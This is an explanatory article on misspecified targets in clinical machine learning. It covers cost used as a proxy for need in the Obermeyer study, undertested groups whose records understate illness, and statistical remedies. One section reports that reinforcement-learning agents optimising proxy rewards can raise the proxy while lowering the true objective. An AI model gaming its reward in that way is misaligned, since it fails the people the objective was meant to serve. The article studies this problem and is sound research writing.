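# Reward misspecification in clinical machine learning: cost, survival and quality-adjusted life years as objectives when past care was unequal

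## How a clinical model turns an outcome into a decision

Clinical machine learning fits statistical models to the records of past patients and uses their output to guide the care of new ones. Some models support diagnosis, while others help hospitals and insurers decide who gets scarce care, such as extra nursing support, an intensive care bed or the next transplant.

A computer cannot optimise health directly, so developers have to give it a recorded number to optimise, such as the cost of a patient's care or whether and when the patient died. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health-related quality of life, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. All of these numbers come from health services that have not treated everyone equally well. Such unequal care can cause reward misspecification, a mismatch between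 the quantity a system optimises and the outcome its users want.

### From an outcome to a place on a list

A hypothetical hospital has 4,000 heart failure patients and 200 places in a home-monitoring programme. Its managers want a model to allocate the places, but must first decide what the places are for. They could prioritise need, which is how ill a patient is or how much care the illness requires, whether or not anyone recorded it. Or they could prioritise benefit, which is how much better a patient would do with home monitoring than without it. Developers should choose this ideal target before they work with any data, according to Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), because it embodies their values.

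Neither need nor benefit sits in a database. The hospital has admissions, bills, test results and dates of death. Its developers pick one of these, say emergency admission within a year, and that becomes the target, or label: the recorded quantity that they train the model to predict. (Usage varies. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, treat the two words as synonyms, while Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, keep "target" for the thing a study claims to predict and "label" for the classification in the data.)

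A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one. Every proxy is somewhat inaccurate, but the damaging case is label bias, where the gap between the model's target and the intended quantity differs systematically between groups. For example, if distance or distrust keeps poorer patients away from the emergency department, their admissions will understate their illness by more than other patients' admissions do.

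Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give a notation for the remaining steps. Write X for what the hospital knows about a patient (age, diagnoses, prescriptions) and Y for the target. Training produces an estimate of

R(X) = E[Y | X],

the average recorded outcome among past patients who looked like this one. That number is the score. The hospital then picks a threshold t and offers a place to everyone with R(X) > t. In this case the budget fixes t. With 200 places for 4,000 patients, t is whatever score cuts off the top 5 per cent, which makes it a capacity threshold. The patient ranked 201st gets the usual outpatient appointment.

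The formula omits the treatment that the "past patients who looked like this one" had already received from their doctors. The pattern of those doctors' treatment decisions is the historical policy. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model fitted to pooled records averages over whatever interventions past patients happened to receive. The score doesn't show those interventions, and it can be wrong when the mix of interventions changes or when another jurisdiction adopts the model.

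Before the model goes live, somebody will probably check it for fairness, often by testing calibration by group, which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If men and women who score 0.3 both go on to have emergency admissions 30 per cent of the time, the model passes at that score. But the check uses the target itself as the outcome, so the result would be the same if the women with that score were much sicker than the men but came to hospital less. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy group fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity.

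### Need and benefit can rank patients differently

Suppose two of the 4,000 patients are candidates for the last home-monitoring place. The first has a 60 per cent chance of dying within the year without monitoring and a 58 per cent chance with it, because the disease is too advanced for monitoring to help much. The second has a 20 per cent chance without monitoring and a 10 per cent chance with it. Ranking by need gives the place to the first patient, but ranking by benefit gives it to the second, whose risk of death would fall by ten percentage points rather than two.

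Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention and Y(1) is the outcome with it. A hospital that ranks patients by baseline risk, the usual measure of need, uses E[Y(0) | X]. One that ranks them by benefit uses E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], with the sign reversed when the outcome is a bad one such as death. When the outcome is survival time, this difference is the expected life-years gained.

The two rankings also differ in real data. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reviews a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large randomised trial of intensive blood pressure control. The reanalysis used a causal forest, a machine learning method that estimates how much a treatment changes a patient's outcome instead of predicting the outcome. Intensive treatment of everyone with a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg or more cut cardiovascular risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Among patients for whom the forest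 predicted some benefit, the reduction was 9.36 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of treating by predicted benefit, because estimated effect is used both to select the patients and to measure the result. Still, the gap is wide, and the results were consistent when a cardiovascular risk score replaced blood pressure as the marker of risk.

Inoue also describes a reanalysis of an experiment in Oregon, which had found that Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, made no significant difference to blood pressure on average. The reanalysis found that blood pressure did improve in a subgroup of people with little or no previous health spending, whom a ranking by past spending would have put last.

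Developers who assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most can treat targeting as a pure prediction problem. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, identifies this as the key assumption behind algorithms that select patients for extra care. The assumption is sometimes harmless. Liu and colleagues borrow the example of an umbrella, which keeps its owner dry whenever it rains, so the owner needs only a weather forecast to decide whether to carry it. A drug is different, because a forecast of how ill a patient will be doesn't show whether the drug would help.

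There are still decent reasons to rank by need. Many people think the sickest have the first claim, and benefit is much harder to estimate because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that targeting by risk tended to beat random allocation, and that real datasets can contain too little information to estimate reliably who benefits. With a simulated, more accurate estimator, targeting by benefit did better than targeting by risk unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. The case for ranking by benefit therefore depends partly on data that many hospitals lack.

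### The same fault in prediction and in reinforcement learning

The heart failure model uses supervised learning. It predicts a label, and a person or a fixed rule acts on the prediction. In reinforcement learning, the system chooses the actions itself, such as a sequence of drug doses, and developers train it to maximise a number, the reward, over time. Most of the literature on misspecified objectives developed around reinforcement learning.

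Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) argue in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers optimise a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than what they want. The proxy may include the right goals but give them the wrong weights. It may replace one goal with another, as when a traffic system maximises average vehicle speed instead of minimising commuting time. Or it may cover too little, as when a city monitors speed only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies in four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward, meaning the objective each proxy stood for. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and more capable agents tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

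One of the environments simulated blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. Its proxy reward was a medical measure of glycaemic risk, and its true reward included the economic cost of treatment. Someone has to decide which reward counts as the true one, in medicine as much as in a simulator. An insurer might accept the labels used here, but a patient might well reverse them.

Ordinary clinical rewards have similar faults. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that rewarding shorter stays can encourage premature discharge. Death within 90 days, another common choice, depends partly on factors outside clinical care, such as socioeconomic status, according to *Beyond Prediction* (2025).

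A wrong label and a wrong reward are the same fault. In both cases, developers choose a number, an optimiser fits the system to it, and nothing in the training refers to the outcome the developers had in mind. A prediction model with a threshold is already a simple policy, since it either gives a patient a place or does not. Reinforcement learning optimises harder. A prediction model reproduces the error in its label, whereas a reinforcement learning system searches for whatever actions raise the reward and may find some that harm the patient. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising a proxy typically improves the true objective up to a point, after which further optimisation makes it worse.

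### Three routes from unequal care to a wrong objective

Developers may choose the wrong quantity to predict. Widely used tools for enrolling patients in care-management programmes, for instance, predict future spending and treat it as a measure of need. Even accurate bills measure what a health system spent, which depends on access to care as well as illness. Liu and colleagues warn against attributing this choice to naivety, because hospitals collect much of their data to get paid and cost is the measure they have. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others.

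Alternatively, developers choose the right quantity, and the health service has recorded it less completely in one group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses incomplete observation as a product:

recorded outcome = Z × true outcome,

where Z is 1 if someone observed the outcome and 0 if nobody did. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors test 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, without regard to who is ill. Even if the test never errs, the records will show rates of 18 and 12 per cent. An untested patient can enter the training data as a healthy one, and the label then records, as Adebamowo and colleagues put it, an absence of testing and not an absence of disease. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in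 healthcare*, gives the example of skin cancer. A biopsy is a reliable test, but Black patients in the US typically get their diagnosis at a later stage, so the data may contain too few of their early cancers.

Even when the quantity is right and the record complete, the outcome may itself be the product of worse treatment. The standard example, which Tal retells, involves better treatment, but the mechanism is the same. In 1995 a team that included Rich Caruana, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was building models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A rule-based algorithm trained on the same data then produced an odd rule, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Physicians said the likely explanation was that they often sent asthmatic patients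 straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. The deaths had been counted correctly, but a hospital that ranked patients by predicted mortality would have denied asthmatics priority for the care that had kept them alive.

If one group gets later or poorer treatment, more of its members die, and the model links those extra deaths to the patients' characteristics rather than to their treatment. Whether this hurts the group depends on how the score is used. Its members gain priority when hospital beds go to patients with a high predicted risk of death, but lose it when a service reserves a scarce treatment for people likely to survive.

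In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) make a finer division, into five sources of bias. "Outcome measurement error" includes choosing the wrong quantity and some kinds of faulty record. "Selective labels" are outcomes observed only after certain decisions. "Intervention effects" occur when treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the asthmatics. The other two, selection bias and confounding, concern how past decision-makers chose whom to treat and what information they used. A single dataset can have several of these biases at once.

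### Why accuracy and more data do not help

Better prediction, the usual remedy for a poor model, does not solve the problem here. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, shows why by asking what concerns would remain if a model predicted its label perfectly. With cost as the label, all of them would remain, because a perfect forecast of next year's bills still ranks under-served patients too low. A perfect forecast of recorded diagnoses would omit every diagnosis that was missed. And a model that predicted exactly which pneumonia patients would die under the historical policy would not show how an asthmatic would fare without intensive care. Tal also concludes that this last kind of error persists even when labels reflect medical reality perfectly.

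More records of the same kind reduce random error but not the gap between recorded outcomes and need. As the dataset grows, the estimate approaches E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome, however far that is from the average need. In the testing example, ten times as many patients would yield the same 18 and 12 per cent with narrower margins of error.

Ceccon and colleagues tested this. In one experiment, they took a large collection of chest X-rays, treated its labels as correct, and relabelled some of the diseased women in the training data as healthy. They left the test data unchanged and measured how much higher the model's detection rate for disease was in men than in women. With the original labels, the gap was 0.01. Relabelling 20 per cent of the diseased women raised it to 0.09, and relabelling 80 per cent raised it to 0.40. Removing every woman from the training data raised it only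 to 0.06.

They also tested whether including a disadvantaged group helps when 20 per cent of its positive labels are wrong. In six of eight comparisons, across medical and non-medical datasets, the gap was smaller when they left the group out. Most of those differences are within the noise of ten repeated runs, and including the group still seemed to help slightly for the chest X-rays, so the experiment is weak evidence for leaving anyone out. It does show that adding mislabelled patients does not reliably narrow the gap. Removing race or sex from the inputs is not a reliable fix either, because a model can often infer them from other features. For example, a classifier could tell men from women almost without error from the X-ray images alone.

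Data collected after a model goes into use can be more misleading than data collected before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that withholds venovenous ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold, they will not receive ECMO, their survival may worsen, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the prediction.

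## Spending used as a measure of need

Spending is the best-documented example of a wrong target in medicine. Some commercial scores use predicted spending to select US patients for care management. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these scores and showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

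Outsiders who study commercial algorithms usually have to guess how they work. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to its cause because they had the scores, the data behind them, the variable that the developers had chosen to predict and the patients' later medical records. They did not name the product, but PBS, in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, owned by Optum, a health services company within UnitedHealth Group.

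### How the hospital used the scores

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. They are meant to catch problems such as heart or kidney failure before the patient needs hospital care. The programmes are expensive, so health systems reserve them for a small share of patients and rely on algorithms to identify those patients.

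The study covered primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were enrolled in risk-based contracts, under which a health system carries some of the financial risk of its patients' care. It mainly compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White without another race or ethnicity. Their average age was 51, 63 per cent were women, and 71 per cent had commercial insurance. The rest had Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

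Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to give every patient a score. The claims gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, and the developers had deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor background information and asked them to consider the programme. Doctors got no prompt for patients below the 55th percentile, who might be just as ill as those above it.

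### Sicker at the same score

An ordinary calibration check compares groups on the model's own target. Obermeyer and colleagues ran that check and then repeated it with health as the outcome. Write R for the score and H for a patient's health in the following year. If the score measured need, then at every value of R

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

Their main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

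They also looked at test results for blood pressure, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar), LDL cholesterol, creatinine (which rises as the kidneys fail) and haematocrit (which falls in anaemia). At a given score, Black patients were less healthy on all five, although a later Chicago Booth guide, which Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan helped to write, limits the claim to most lab values at most levels of risk. Systolic pressure differed by 5.7 mmHg and HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in overall mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively. These mortality figures are extrapolated from other populations and are not based on deaths at the hospital.

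The programme could have distorted the comparison, because high scorers got extra help that might have improved their health before anyone measured it. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

The researchers used a simulation to express the gap in terms of places on the programme. They set a threshold for selection, such as the 97th percentile, and compared a White patient just above it with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

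The second number, 46.5 per cent, is best taken as a measure of how large the disparity was, not as an estimate of what a repaired algorithm would achieve. The swaps relied on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. They also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the line stayed below it. When the same team trained a working model to predict chronic conditions, the Black share of its top group was 26.7 per cent.

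### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. If anything, Black patients cost slightly more than White patients with the same score, so a fairness check on cost would not have revealed a problem.

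The problem was in the relationship between illness and spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Raw averages hide this gap because Black patients were sicker overall. Across the whole sample, they had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 against $7,540). An analyst who looked only at average costs might have concluded that Black patients were getting plenty of care.

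Two hypothetical patients, Helen and Ruth, have the same illnesses, equally severe, and each needs $10,000 worth of care next year. Helen lives near her clinic, sees her specialists on time and receives all the care she needs. Ruth struggles to get time off work or a lift to the hospital, so she misses a fifth of the care she needs, and her care costs $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly would forecast $10,000 for Helen and $8,000 for Ruth. If only patients with forecasts above $9,000 get a nurse, Ruth will not get one, even though she needs as much care as Helen.

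More generally, let *a* be the share of needed care that a patient actually receives, so that

spending = *a* × need.

A threshold of *t* on spending is equivalent to a threshold of *t*/*a* on need. The need threshold is $9,000 for people with Helen's access (*a* = 1) and $11,250, or 25 per cent higher, for people with Ruth's (*a* = 0.8). Among people whose need falls between those two figures, those with Helen's access are admitted and those with Ruth's are not. Lowering the spending threshold to $8,000 would admit Ruth, but it would require more places, and people with her access would still have to be 25 per cent sicker than people with Helen's to qualify.

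Missed care can lead to emergencies later, so unequal care does not lower spending by a fixed proportion. Black patients at the hospital had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Overall, spending on their care was still too low for how ill they were.

### Three targets compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race. The team trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, looking at the patients it placed at or above the 97th percentile.

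| Target in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As expected, each model does best on its own target. No column of outcomes varies by more than 4.4 percentage points across the models, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles. Developers comparing these models on accuracy would have seen several respectable options and little reason to worry about which one they picked.

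The figures also weaken the business case for predicting total cost. A health system that pays for nurses in order to save money should care about the costs that nurses can prevent. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, care management raises spending on primary care and home help, and any savings come from preventing crises. The model trained on total cost captured 18.7 per cent of avoidable costs, hardly more than the 18.2 per cent captured by the model trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than both. By switching from total to avoidable cost, a hospital could therefore have found more of the spending it hoped to prevent and selected about 50 per cent more Black patients.

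The team contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The company then repeated it on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same pattern. By one measure of the bias, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. (Because this is a total for the whole dataset, it can't be set beside the averages of 4.8 and 3.8.)

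The researchers and the company next tried to reduce the disparity by replacing the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. They kept the patients, predictors and training procedure the same. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Since only the label changed, this is good evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. It is weaker evidence that patients would benefit, because part of the improvement comes from adding health to the target and then measuring success by health. The experiment also did not test whether anyone got a place on a programme or stayed out of hospital as a result.

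### How far the result carries

The study examined one product in one health system. The company's replication used the same algorithm, so it is better evidence about other health systems than about other products. Evidence about other products is less direct. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers have since replicated the finding in other settings with other partners. They also released their code with a synthetic version of the data, which has allowed others to check the work, including in a later reanalysis with fewer predictors.

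Chicago Booth describes a related case in emergency departments. Nearly every emergency department in the US sorts arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. This forecast has the same weakness as a forecast of cost, because resource use varies with race and insurance. At a large academic medical centre, researchers asked emergency physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then checked how often the index caught them. It caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. In triage, unlike in care management, a quick assessment of someone who turns out to be fine uses few resources, so missed cases matter more than false alarms.

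Estimates of how many people these tools affect vary. The 2019 paper cites an industry figure of roughly 200 million Americans a year for this class of tools, Chicago Booth refers to tens of millions, and Obermeyer told the US Senate in 2024 that the number was up to 150 million. These figures all cover people the algorithms score or influence, and nobody has counted how many lost a place in a care program as a result.

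#### Income and insurance

Everyone in the sample was insured, so a lack of insurance does not explain the spending gap. Insured people can still have trouble getting care if they lack transport, can't leave work or children, or don't know when to seek help, and these problems are more common among the poor. Race may also affect spending more directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

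The main comparisons hold illness constant but not income, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to poverty rather than race itself. This hardly matters for correcting the scores, because cost understates need either way, but it matters more for working out who else the scores rank too low. Obermeyer's written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), extends the finding to poorer, rural and less-educated patients. The mechanism makes that likely, but the 2019 study compared Black and White patients. Its sample also included nobody on Medicaid, and the national replication covered only people with commercial insurance, so the poorest patients are largely missing from both.

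There is even less evidence on disability. At the same Senate hearing, Mark Sendak, a physician who develops clinical algorithms at Duke University, said that almost no empirical studies had looked for disability bias in the algorithms then in use.

#### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, which might have reduced the effect of a bad score, as Optum argued in its defence. The enrolment records allow a partial test of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated random enrolment within each percentile of the score, at the hospital's actual rates, and got 18.3 per cent. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, because their test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.83, which means chance could easily account for it.

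If the hospital had kept the same number of enrolments at each score but picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 26.9 per cent of those enrolled would have been Black. That group would also have accounted for 6.4 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3 per cent for the people who actually enrolled. This suggests that a doctor's review is a poor substitute for a better target. It doesn't prove that doctors judged badly, because enrolment also depended on where patients got their primary care, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether they had kept their insurance and other factors that the simulations could not include.

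#### Whether chronic conditions are a fair yardstick

Poor access to care can reduce a patient's count of chronic conditions as well as their spending, because patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. Chicago Booth acknowledges this, and adds that even blood pressure readings exist only for people who see a clinician. If Black patients at the hospital had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true gap in need was wider than the study found.

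The count could also exaggerate the gap because it gives a mild condition the same weight as a grave one. In the whole sample, high blood pressure, uncomplicated diabetes and obesity account for more than half of the difference in the count between Black and White patients, although kidney failure, heart failure and complicated diabetes were also more common among Black patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses instead of the same number, the spending gap shrank from $1,801 to $1,144, so a little over a third of it reflected which illnesses people had.

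The strongest reason to accept this measure of need is that the diagnoses and the blood tests lead to the same conclusion despite having different weaknesses. But neither measures how much a patient would benefit from help. The study did not estimate whether the Black patients who weren't given a nurse would have gained more from one than the White patients who were. It adopted the industry's assumption that the people with the greatest needs gain the most, and showed that the algorithm failed even under that assumption.

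### What happened to cost-based scores

Optum did not dispute the researchers' numbers and, in a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, thanked them for confirming that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". But in a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Optum called their conclusion "misleading", saying that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information customers should use, the most important being the doctor's expertise. According to the Star Tribune article *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, UnitedHealth added that the product used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

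This reply is partly fair, because a customer who read the clinical measures alongside the score could have spotted a patient like Ruth. But the hospital in the study enrolled the patients with the highest scores by default, and its doctors hardly changed the racial mix of those enrolled.

Regulators reacted quickly. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to two federal agencies and five of the largest health companies, as Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. Scientific American reported in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that eight leading insurers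 and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

Obermeyer described what followed at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, whose official record is *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He testified that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm so that it predicted a different outcome, with much less bias. He did not know whether the company was selling the rebuilt version or the original. He also said that none of the companies with such algorithms had publicly disavowed them. Wyden, who chaired the hearing, suggested that 100 million patients were still affected. Obermeyer did not endorse the number, but said he believed that cost-predicting algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn.

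That is the judgement of a well-placed observer rather than a survey of the market. A company could have changed its target without announcing it, and outsiders would have trouble telling. In 2024, Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* still advertised Impact Pro as a way to find the people "who will benefit most" from health management programmes by predicting "future risk". Those phrases would fit a model of cost, illness or benefit equally well, so they do not show whether Optum has changed its target.

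Obermeyer asked the senators to address this ambiguity. If an algorithm predicts cost, he argued, its developer should not be allowed to advertise it as predicting "health risks" or "health needs". He also wanted algorithms tested for accuracy on independent data, both overall and within legally protected groups. He disclosed an interest in such testing, as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, a company that offers it free of charge with philanthropic support. The labelling rule needs to come first, because a test helps only once the developer has stated what the algorithm predicts and someone has compared that target with the decision the algorithm will inform.

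In the June 2026 KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study. KFF's summary emphasizes that the context around data determines how useful and fair an algorithm is, and mentions no change to any particular product.

Some newer tools are designed to identify unmet need. California's Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, has a public system called Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST), which estimates each month which members are at increased risk of poor outcomes. The California Department of Health Care Services' *RSST Transparency Executive Summary* includes missed preventive visits, unmanaged behavioural health conditions and unstable housing among the unmet needs that the system should identify. A missed visit lowers a patient's spending, so a cost target would tend to lower the patient's priority, but under RSST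 the missed visit can count as a reason for outreach.

The Californian system also rates risk in five separate areas instead of adding everything into one number. According to the department's *RSST At A Glance*, it rates members as low, medium-rising or high risk in each area, and a high rating in any one makes the member high-risk overall, so an average can't hide a serious problem. Past use of care, such as emergency visits, is still among the predictors, so unequal access can still influence the ratings. The documents describe how the system should work, but it would take empirical testing to establish whether it finds under-served patients more reliably than a cost score.

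Cost forecasts remain a natural choice for setting payments. Medicare uses risk adjustment to pay private insurers more for members who are likely to cost more, so that insurers have less reason to enrol only healthy people. Spending is close to the right target here because the payments have to cover members' bills. But if a group has received too little care, a formula fitted to past spending sets lower payments for its members and leaves insurers less money to make up the shortfall. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI warns in a policy brief that the design of this formula can have major effects on spending, access and health outcomes.

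## Records that understate illness in some groups

Using illness instead of cost as the target removes one error but leaves another, because an illness enters the records only if somebody looks for it. For example, some standard definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on a blood culture, so a patient whose doctor never ordered one counts as not having sepsis.

### Untested patients counted as healthy

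Developers often label untested patients as negative, and not only for sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give the usual justification, which is that a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction of people who get tests. But as in the earlier example of two equally ill groups, the convention makes whichever group gets fewer tests look healthier. In general, if the test never gives a false positive,

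recorded rate = true rate × probability of detection,

where the probability of detection is the chance that someone who has the illness gets a test that finds it.

Uneven detection can make the sicker of two groups look healthier. Suppose that 10 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women arriving at an emergency department have a heart condition, and that doctors detect 80 per cent of the men's cases and 60 per cent of the women's. The recorded rates will be 8 per cent in men and 7.2 per cent in women. The women are a fifth more likely to have the condition, but a model fitted to these records will rate them as the lower-risk group. If doctors then use the model's scores to decide whom to test, they will miss even more of the women's cases.

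Statisticians call an unobserved outcome censored, and Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups. They reserve "undertesting" for a difference between groups in how often patients at the same risk are tested. A healthier group may get fewer tests because it needs fewer, which is disparate censorship without undertesting. Equal testing rates can hide undertesting if one group is sicker and should be tested more.

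*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing of Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, 69.6 per cent of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, against 60.5 per cent of Black patients' visits. However, the White patients were older, and triage nurses had rated them as more urgent. When the researchers matched visits on age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the gap shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients still had slightly more blood cultures (10.3 per cent against 9.5), while Black patients had more troponin tests, which detect heart damage (19.3 per cent against 17.2). The second hospital, in Michigan, had similar gaps.

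These differences are small, but they can still matter. A blood culture rate of 9.5 per cent is about 8 per cent lower than a rate of 10.3 per cent. If the missing cultures were spread evenly over infected and uninfected patients, Black patients' recorded infection rate would be too low by the same 8 per cent, relative to White patients'. If doctors skipped cultures only for uninfected patients, the records would have missed no infections. Counts of test orders can't show which of these happened. The troponin result is a reason not to assume which group is affected, since a heart attack model trained at these hospitals might understate White patients' risk instead.

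Characteristics other than race could also matter. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of lactate tests in intensive care, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) suggest that sex and language proficiency may affect a patient's chance of being tested.

### When uneven testing distorts a ranking

A hospital with limited places mostly needs its model to rank patients correctly. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens used proofs and simulations to work out when uneven testing makes the ranking less accurate for one group than for another. For simplicity, they assumed that a patient's recorded characteristics fully determine whether the patient is ill.

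Uneven testing does not lower one group's scores relative to the other's when both groups have the same mix of characteristics and those characteristics are related to illness in the same way. The model then cannot distinguish the groups, so cases missed in one group lower the scores of both.

More often the groups' characteristics differ, such as when one group has more high blood pressure and so a higher risk. In the simulations, undertesting the higher-risk group made the model rank that group's patients less accurately, and the gap between the groups widened as doctors missed more cases. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect because that group had fewer cases to miss, and the gap in AUC never exceeded 0.01.

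The hardest case is when the same symptoms mean different things in different groups, as can happen with heart attacks in women and men. A model's ranking of patients by risk is still reliable if doctors choose whom to test using the signs that determine illness in each group, and weight those signs correctly relative to each other. If doctors look for the typical male symptoms in women, they will miss some of the highest-risk women and test some of the lowest-risk ones, and a model trained on the results will rank women's risk poorly.

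All this concerns how the model ranks patients, not the level of risk it predicts. Missed cases make the predicted risks too low, so a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent could still treat too few people, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

### Estimating the missing results

The simplest remedy is to train the model only on tested patients. With enough data, this gives the right answer if doctors used only information in the record to decide whom to test. But it can discard most of the data, and it leaves few examples of the kinds of patients whom doctors rarely test.

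*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that uses data from every patient. It adapts expectation maximisation, a standard technique for incomplete data that alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model to those guesses.

1. Fit a model of illness to the tested patients. Fit a second model of how likely doctors were to test each patient, given the patient's characteristics and group. Call the two estimated probabilities ŷ and t̂.
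2. Give each patient a provisional label Q. Tested patients keep their result, 0 or 1. Untested patients get the current ŷ, say 0.3, instead of an automatic 0.
3. Refit the illness model to minimise the total over all patients of L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷt̂). Here ỹ is the label in the original record, and L is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that is far from the label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

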